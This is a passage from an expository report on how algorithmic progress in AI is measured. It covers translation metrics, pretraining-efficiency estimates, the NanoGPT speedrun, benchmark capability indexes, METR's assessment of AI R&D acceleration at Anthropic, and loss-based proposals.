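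A metric that uses a reference translation can do much better. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems on the 2026 passages that had a human translation. They used chrF, a simple relative of BLEU that compares letter sequences, and got a τ of 0.82, which means about 91 percent of pairs of systems were in the right order. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2025, which are averages over separate language pairs. A wide range of quality also makes ranking easier, because any metric can distinguish a very weak system from a strong one. The metrics are least reliable for the top systems, which are the ones forecasters mostly care about.

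Language models can also judge translations. The best evaluator in *Beyond Prompts* found errors about as well as human experts, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. But *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that its evaluator gave the translations humans wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the field, and the corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3. The human judges ranked the translations written from scratch first.

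### No separate bill for translation

The 61-fold figure could be calculated because both systems only translated, so all their training compute went into translation. That is no longer true of the best systems. In 2025, all but one of the outside entries used generative language models, and most of those started from a model someone else had already trained. Gemini 2.5 Pro also writes programs and answers medical questions, and Google trained it once for all of these purposes.

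Counting a general language model's whole training run as compute used for translation would wrongly suggest that translation methods have become far less efficient, since nobody would train such a model only to translate. PaLM, a language model that Google described in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly 100,000 times as many as the larger Transformer of 2017.

The opposite choice is to count only the extra training that turns a general model into a translator, which makes translation look as if it takes almost no compute. WMT's *constrained* track allows a similar undercount. Its final models may have at most 20 billion parameters, but developers can use larger models during development, for example by training the small model to imitate a large one. The small model's training compute then leaves out most of the compute behind its quality, much as timing Stockfish leaves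 out the compute that went into its neural network.

One could also assign part of the training compute to translation, for instance in proportion to the share of the training text that helps with it, but nobody knows how large that share is. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found that PaLM's training text accidentally included more than 30 million pairs of translated passages in at least 44 languages. In experiments with smaller models, removing such bilingual text made translation substantially worse, but the effect shrank as the models grew. Larger models apparently learn more of what they need from text in a single language, and the same text teaches them everything else they can do, so there is no separate amount of translation data to measure.

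Running compute is easier to assign, because a model that is translating isn't doing anything else. Kocmi and colleagues recorded what it cost to translate the main 2025 test set with each model. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word:

| Model | Output (million tokens) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.4 | $250.80 |
| Claude 4 | 3.5 | $60.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5 | $31.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | $6.60 |
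| Qwen3-235B | 3.4 | $2.50 |

Gemini reasoned before it answered, which made its output almost five times as long as GPT-4.1's. Some of its lead may therefore come from using more compute at inference. Prices are only a rough guide to compute, since they include each company's profit margin.

The leading entries of 2026 make even this harder to count. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write a series of candidate translations, each refining the last, and then compare them in pairs to vote for the best. This improved the results without training a new model, but each finished translation required many calls to existing models. An analyst could still compare such a system's quality with that of a single call at the same running compute.

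For training compute, the nearest equivalent to the 61-fold comparison would be to train a translation-only system with current methods until human judges rated it as highly as Gemini, then compare its compute with that of an older translation-only system. However, developers who already have a general model have little reason to pay for training such a system.

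## Language-model pretraining: gains that depend on scale

Nobody can say how much of a general model's training compute goes into translation. In the first stage of training, however, all the compute serves one purpose that researchers can score. During this stage, called *pretraining*, the model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its *loss* depends on the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next:

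loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model's loss on a token is 0.69 if it gave the right token a probability of 50 percent, and 4.6 if it gave it 1 percent. A model that divided its probability equally among 27 tokens at every step, including the right one, would have an average loss of about 3.28, because *e*^3.28 is about 27.

Loss avoids several of the problems with BLEU. Any text can serve as a test because it contains the right answers, so nobody has to write reference translations or judge the output. Loss is also continuous, so it reflects improvements too small to change a right-or-wrong answer. And it falls along regular scaling curves, so researchers can estimate how much compute an old method would have needed to reach a given loss. But losses can't be compared across different texts, or across models that split text into tokens differently. AI developers also disagreed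 in 2026 about how well loss measures what a model can do.

### Half the compute every eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, adapted the statistical method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image recognition. They gathered published results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. That gave them 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, each scored on one of three standard texts. They fitted variants of this equation:

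loss = *A* / (*N* × *e*^(*at*))^*α* + *B* / (*D* × *e*^(*bt*))^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text and *t* is the time in years. The first term is the error from having too small a model, and the second is the error from having too little text. *a* and *b* represent algorithmic progress. As time passes, a model of a given size performs like a larger one, and a given amount of text has the effect of more text.

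The rounded estimates imply that *a* is about 0.06 and *b* about 0.90. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two rates add up to 0.96 a year. Efficiency then doubles every ln 2 / 0.96 years, or 8.7 months. The published median, calculated from unrounded values, is 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The data don't support attributing almost all of this progress to better use of text, as the fitted equation does. Neither *a* nor *b* is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to resampled data, the two rates tended to move in opposite directions, so only their combined effect is reasonably certain.

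Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. A doubling every 8.4 months gives a gain of about 20,000-fold over ten years. Over the same period, a doubling every 14.3 months gives only about 340-fold, and one every 4.5 months gives over 100 million-fold. They caution that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between two actual models. Early researchers didn't train models with enough compute for such a comparison.

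A more direct check is to measure how much less compute later models needed to match an older model's loss. The result depends on which older model is used. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, but for Megatron-LM, another 2019 model, it halved every 14.9 months.

Even a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms would be smaller than the contribution of hardware and spending, because training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models, using Shapley values to divide the improvement in predictions among its sources, and credited 60 to 95 percent of it to larger models and more text.

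The measured gain also includes the effect of better training text, which the equation doesn't separate from that of better algorithms. Part of the gain comes from newer models taking more preceding text into account, which lowers their loss. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from this was 10 to 60 percent as large as the reduction from all the measured algorithmic progress.

### When better laboratories choose different budgets

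The equation assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some developers have better algorithms than others, and that developers probably consider the quality of their algorithms when deciding how much compute and text to use.

If developers with better algorithms also use more text, the statistical model attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the text and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if those developers use less text, because text then appears to help less than it does. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45 percent a year, but the estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between the hidden quality of developers' algorithms and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

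Whitfill doesn't know the true correlation, but one comparison suggests that it is negative. In experiments that kept the algorithms fixed, the exponent *β* was about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated it at 0.04. They divide by *β* to estimate the rate of progress, so if the experimental value is right, their estimated rate is about nine times too high.

Dividing the rate by nine has a much larger effect than dividing the total gain by nine. At *b* = 0.90, text becomes about 8,100 times as effective in ten years, compared with only about 2.7 times at a ninth of that rate.

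Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues think the range of models explains the difference. About 80 percent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, a range in which scaling curves with quite different exponents look similar. The factor of nine therefore gives reason to distrust the original estimate but does not reliably correct it. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers, rather than market conditions, determine the compute and the algorithms.

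### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain from the newer one |
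|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| Rescaling values before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 times |
| AdamW training algorithm | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Less than 1.05 times |

All the tested changes together gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, smaller than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, would make the modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times. For four changes that developers made to the Transformer after 2017, multiplying the separate gains gives a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold.

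Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, because the old engine doesn't fit the new parts. Testing each old part this way would then exaggerate how much each new part contributed. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from fitted scaling curves, while a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7.

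Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so their estimates come from other studies. The estimated gains were about twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, threefold for better training text and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

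### Gains that grow with compute

The missing gain could come from improvements that are worth more in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute *C*:

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the floor, the loss that remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. At the scale of the largest models of 2017, the fitted curves imply a difference of about 77 times. Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's advantage as a single number, 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

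The older version of the Transformer, without the four changes made after 2017, had an exponent of −0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as practically the same as −0.093, so they count the four changes as equally valuable at every scale. But even this difference would nearly double the changes' value over a millionfold increase in compute.

The second scale-dependent improvement is a better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published an influential rule, based on fairly small models, that put most additional compute into size. The 2022 Chinchilla rule increases size and text in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results over part of the range that Kaplan's group tested, then diverge, so the Chinchilla rule saves more compute as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated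 this saving with a formula, assuming that developers followed the Kaplan rule and then switched to the Chinchilla rule, although nobody knows which rule developers used for many of the models.

Their reconstruction for a typical budget of 2023, 1.3 × 10²² operations, is:

| Source of the gain since 2012 | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
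| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Improvements worth the same at every scale, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. Together, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain.

This leaves a factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. However, the 3,360 covers 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues' extrapolation to 22,000 starts in 2014. Doubling every eight months for the full eleven years would give about 93,000, and the gap would be a factor of 28. The gap could come from better text, better tokens or many small improvements that nobody tested.

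The figure of 3,360 is also a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, assuming six operations per parameter for each token. That is about 65,000 times less than the 2023 budget. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller and 25 percent larger. It ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total. Better settings for the LSTM could still reduce the difference, since researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs.

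### The same two curves, different rates

The Transformer's advantage at a given budget also depends on which of the two methods gets that budget, as in Christiano's two chess matches. The rounded curves give:

| Budget (operations) | Transformer's advantage if the LSTM has this budget | Advantage if the Transformer has it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 times | 15 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 times | 91 times |
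| 10²⁰ | 93 times | 540 times |

Now suppose that a company keeps using the same Transformer but increases its training compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, which takes a little over three years at the typical growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. Its efficiency rises from 91 to 540 times that of an LSTM, which looks like rapid algorithmic progress, but the algorithm hasn't changed and a comparison with the previous year's Transformer would show no progress.

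Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of Transformers that all use mixture of experts. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it stays constant at a factor of two. A smooth exponential trend in measured efficiency may therefore come from steady growth in training compute rather than a steady supply of new ideas.

The total gain from 2012 to 2023 also depends on how much compute a developer has. The middle figure in this table is an interpolation from Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and the others are from the joint paper:

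| Training compute (operations) | Gain, 2012–2023 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 20 times | 1.3 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 155 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,360 times | 2.1 times |

For a developer with a very small budget, algorithms improved more slowly than hardware, which would have become 32 times as efficient in ten years under Moore's law.

This also makes important ideas harder to recognize, because an algorithm that saves a lot of compute in large models may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small-scale test. In speech, too, Transformers did worse than LSTMs at small sizes and better at large ones.

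### Why a single multiplier is the wrong model

Cunningham and colleagues explain what this means for the residual, the AI counterpart of economists' Solow residual. In the simple model that researchers use to calculate it,

capability = *A* × *T*

where *T* is training compute and *A*, the residual, is algorithmic efficiency. This model works only if better algorithms multiply the value of every unit of compute by the same amount, whether there is a little compute or a lot. Cunningham and colleagues consider Gundlach's experiments conclusive evidence that they don't. As an extreme alternative, they suggest

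capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min means the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then help only as long as there is enough compute to take advantage of them. Suppose that *A* is 1,000 throughout, and that compute grows from 1 to 10 to 100:

| Compute *T* | True *A* | Capability | Capability / *T*, the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

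The residual grows tenfold at each step, although the algorithms haven't changed. If compute then stays at 100, raising *A* from 1,000 to a million has no effect on capability. A forecaster extrapolating the residual would have expected a thousandfold gain.

The real relationship is less extreme, and the past may not be a good guide to what researchers would do with fixed budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that favor large models because growing budgets gave them a reason to look for such algorithms and the means to test them. With a fixed budget, researchers might look for ways to get more from small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) therefore treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that forecasts based on past progress are invalid.

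### Comparing methods every few months

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that growing budgets inflate measured efficiency gains only slightly when the gains are measured the way AI companies probably measure their own progress. Davidson wants to know whether AI systems that do AI research could improve software at an accelerating rate while the amount of hardware stays nearly constant. The answer depends partly on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown for a given growth in research effort, so a forecast based on inflated gains would be too high.

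Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Mixture of experts might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If researchers discover it while compute budgets are small and measure its value years later, the fourfold gain includes the effect of the compute added in between.

But a company can compare each new model with its previous one. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. From the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms, it estimates that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of the larger budget, it can train a model with the 2026 algorithms using only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. On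 a logarithmic scale, the first method overstates the rate of progress by about 30 percent, a much smaller error than those from using an LSTM as the reference.

The error shrinks further if the company makes the comparison more often, because its budget grows less between comparisons. The most scale-dependent change Gundlach and colleagues found was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Their curves imply that the Transformer's advantage grows by about 15 percent in three months if compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Once the company has switched, both sides of every later comparison use Transformers, so further growth in that advantage is not counted as progress. Bixby's chain of consecutive solver versions works the same way.

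The argument's weak point is that Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress. Davidson asks them to publish the data needed to find out. The argument also applies only to frequent comparisons near the current scale, so it doesn't justify estimates that span a decade, such as the 22,000-fold gain.

### How much of the gain is better data?

Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay in which the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, the measured rate is a weaker guide to how fast researchers find better methods.

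Controlled comparisons suggest that the text used for pretraining made a moderate difference. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study, with training runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, whose developers claim a tenfold gain in efficiency for their new collection of web text. But most of the older web collections in that study were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Researchers have to compare collections by how well the resulting models do on tests other than loss, because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it.

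Gundlach tried to estimate algorithmic gains using attempts to reproduce GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's reproduction matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text, compared with apparently about 100 billion tokens for the original. For the smallest GPT-2, the reduction was about tenfold.

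Better text accounts for only part of these savings. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times over, which teaches a model less than new text does, and probably hadn't chosen the best balance between model size and amount of text. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, in the same amount, made training two to four times as efficient. The filtered text may also have suited HellaSwag especially well. Gundlach therefore doubts that most of the progress in pretraining came from data, but finds the claim more plausible for specialized tests such as advanced mathematics.

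### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the public race to train a small language model, removes the effect of better data by having every entry train on the same web text, FineWeb. Each entry must reach a loss of 3.28 on eight graphics chips of the same type. In the main contest, a model may use at most about 124 million parameters for each token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. METR values the contest because its public history also gives a rough idea of how much human effort each improvement took.

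| Date | Time to reach a loss of 3.28 |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 (Karpathy's starting version) | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| October 2026, previous record | 39.9 seconds |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds |

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the times up to autumn 2025. djdumpling (2026) reports the May record in *modded nanoGPT WR*, and Brunborg (2026) describes the latest record in *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

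Most records improve on the last by very little. After dozens of failed experiments, djdumpling and two classmates cut 0.6 seconds from the training time. Brunborg made training six times as fast with a single record, a larger gain than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. The new method looks up short sequences of tokens, known as n-grams, to retrieve hints for the model. A small model presumably has to learn less about common phrases if it can look them up.

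Even in such a controlled contest, the annual rate depends on the starting date. Before the October record, Gundlach estimated that efficiency had improved 1.61-fold a year at this scale, close to the 1.58-fold in the joint paper. That estimate counts from 2019 because the starting version is similar to GPT-2, so it spreads a total gain of roughly 30-fold over seven years. But the entrants made these improvements after early 2024, and from then until May 2026 the time fell 33-fold, or roughly fivefold a year.

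The two studies also agree less well than their averages suggest. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the joint paper's experiments predict a 2.85-fold total gain, while the speedrun's average rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only for that contest, and that the experiments missed some real improvements.

With the October record, the time has fallen 400-fold in seven years, from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds. That raises the average reduction from 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold a year, so a single record can change the long-run average considerably.

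These rates are for time, which could in principle fall through better use of the chips as well as through fewer operations. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the operations behind each record up to that point, and found that nearly all of the gain came from doing less computation. Everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1. But Karpathy's starting version already used the chips efficiently, so the contest provides little evidence about earlier gains from better chip use.

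Changes to the timing method or software can also affect the times. When the organizers adopted a new way of timing, one record rose from 176 to 179.8 seconds, and a newer version of the programming framework PyTorch raised it to 180.8. A later version cut the time from 178 to 173.8 seconds, a larger gain than many of the official improvements. As the runs get shorter, loading the data and preparing the chips may take up a larger share of the time. Gundlach therefore recommends counting operations and training tokens in future.

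The contest can't show how much an improvement would save in a very large model. Gundlach found similar but slightly smaller gains in a second contest, for models of about 350 million parameters. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scales. Small tests overstate the value of such tricks but understate the Transformer's advantage.

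## General-purpose models: no single task to measure

After pretraining a chatbot or coding assistant, developers train it further, largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and receives a reward for good answers. The model can also use more compute when it runs, by reasoning at length before it answers. Neither improves the pretraining loss, but both can make the model far more useful. People use these models for thousands of different tasks, so no single task is enough to compare an old model with a new one.

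Standard tests, or benchmarks, are the usual substitute, but each one covers a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much better than the first. Its later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning. On most of the benchmarks introduced recently, the best models approach the maximum score within a year or two. Measuring progress over a longer period therefore requires several benchmarks, and few models have been tested on the same ones.

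### Joining tests into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and tests on a single scale. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and the predicted score is:

score = S(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

S is the S-shaped function from the image-recognition model, S(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)). A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope *α* differs between tests. It is low for a test that mixes easy and hard questions, because scores on it rise slowly as models improve.

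An invented example with *α* = 1 shows how tests that share some models link up:

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 12% | – |
| Newer model | – | 88% | 12% |
| Newest model | – | – | 50% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set to 0, the old model's capability is also 0, because it scored 50 percent on that test. It scored 12 percent on the middle test, and S(−2) is 0.12, so that test has a difficulty of 2. The newer model scored 88 percent on the middle test, so its capability is two units higher than that test's difficulty, at 4. It scored 12 percent on the hard test, so that test has a difficulty of 6. The newest model scored 50 percent on the hard test, so its capability is also 6. That is six units above the old model, though the two never took the same test.

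The positions of everything above the middle test depend on the newer model's scores. Suppose its developers had tuned it for the middle test and it would have scored 73 percent without the tuning. Its capability would then be 3, and the hard test and the newest model would both drop from 6 to 5.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They fitted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope at the same time. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they fixed both using WinoGrande. On this scale the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65.

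The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, yet the capability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Based on those two models, 0.55 units is about 13 points on the index.

A single number can't fully describe a model's abilities. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the mix of tests, and Ho and colleagues say their mix probably has too much mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also change the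 mix, because it would double that benchmark's weight.

### From capability to compute

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The slope *k* is the benefit of additional compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of LLaMA models, which Meta trained in several sizes. Models within a family share the same method and data, so differences in capability should come from compute. This avoids having to separate the effects of compute and algorithms in historical records.

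The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b*, which is capability minus *k* × ln(compute), rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Ho's earlier study of pretraining loss found that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, or rose about 2.7-fold a year.

The sixfold estimate is very sensitive to *k*:

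| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly reduction in compute | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

If the algorithms had not improved at all, gaining 0.55 units a year with *k* at 0.168 would have taken *e*^(0.55/0.168), or about 26, times as much compute each year. The estimates imply that training compute actually grew about 4.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 5.9 for algorithms. That factor is 22 with *k* at 0.12, where the required compute growth is 98-fold, and 3.5 with *k* at 0.20, where it is 16-fold. A modest difference between the slopes of families with four models each therefore changes the estimate of algorithmic progress sixfold.

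Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure less than the others but have no strong reason to exclude it. They give an overall range of one- to 50-fold a year, where onefold means no progress. When they instead tracked the models with the highest *b* at each date, whether or not those were the most capable, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year.

They also assume that *k* is the same for every model, which rules out improvements whose benefit depends on scale. They did not have enough data to test this assumption. They excluded distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, because the compute for the final training run leaves out much of the work that went into them.

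The equation has no term for the compute used to run a model, so any benefit from it is counted in *b* as algorithmic progress. GPT-4o scores 1.77, and o1, which reasons before answering, scores 2.28 at its high setting. The difference is nearly a year's progress at the usual rate. Teaching a model to reason usefully is an advance in method, but part of the gain comes from the extra computation on each question.

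Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a comparison of four measures of progress. Progress sped up on three of them, including the ECI, when reasoning models appeared, and the trend was two to three times as steep for reasoning models as for other models. But developers had begun using more compute to run models, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so the trends alone can't show how much each contributed.

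The three measures that showed faster progress rely mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It is based on WeirdML, a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI may have missed a change, however, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

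### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside researchers usually have to guess how much compute a company used. METR had better information for its study of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, because METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the data included training compute for each area of work and the test scores of unreleased models.

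METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Estimate | Speed relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
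|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The acceleration is smaller when other developers' models are included. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's scores for its earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

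Including newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from an earlier figure of about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model. Mowshowitz thinks the results from public models alone could also mean that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

A change of slope on a joined scale is weak evidence by itself. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of cases where there was none. On real data, they found a rise from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. If Anthropic followed a similar path, its progress during METR's baseline period was already fast by earlier standards.

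METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this conclusion. The underlying figures are not public, but Ho and colleagues' equation gives a rough estimate of the growth required. In that equation, compute growing by a constant factor each year adds a constant amount of capability each year, so faster progress requires faster growth in compute. Raising the rate from 0.55 to 1.05 units a year through compute alone would require training compute to grow about 86-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, a change that anyone with access to Anthropic's training records should notice.

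If algorithms were the only cause, the same arithmetic would require the yearly saving in compute to rise from sixfold to about 110-fold, which is implausible. Perhaps reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raise test scores in ways that a formula for training compute captures poorly, or perhaps *k* differs for current models. In either case, test scores rising 1.9 times as fast doesn't mean that algorithmic efficiency grew 1.9 times as fast.

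METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It lists an unusually slow period of earlier progress as one reason the true acceleration could be smaller. Anthropic's benchmarks are also approaching saturation, which makes further gains harder to see.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, including METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

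There are some reasons to trust that judgment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

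### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but the Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and more investment by the organization.

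The two reports can both be true, because they cover different companies and indexes, and one company may get more help from AI than another. They also differ in who did the measuring, since DeepMind assessed itself. DeepMind's account also changed within weeks. In a late November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

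### Loss or test scores?

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed going back to a simpler measure, pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods developers apply after pretraining mostly make use of intelligence that a model gains by learning to predict text. He therefore considers pretraining loss the key to understanding progress in AI. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the two carry the same information. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

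Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next token.

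*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed the figures for METR by fitting two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

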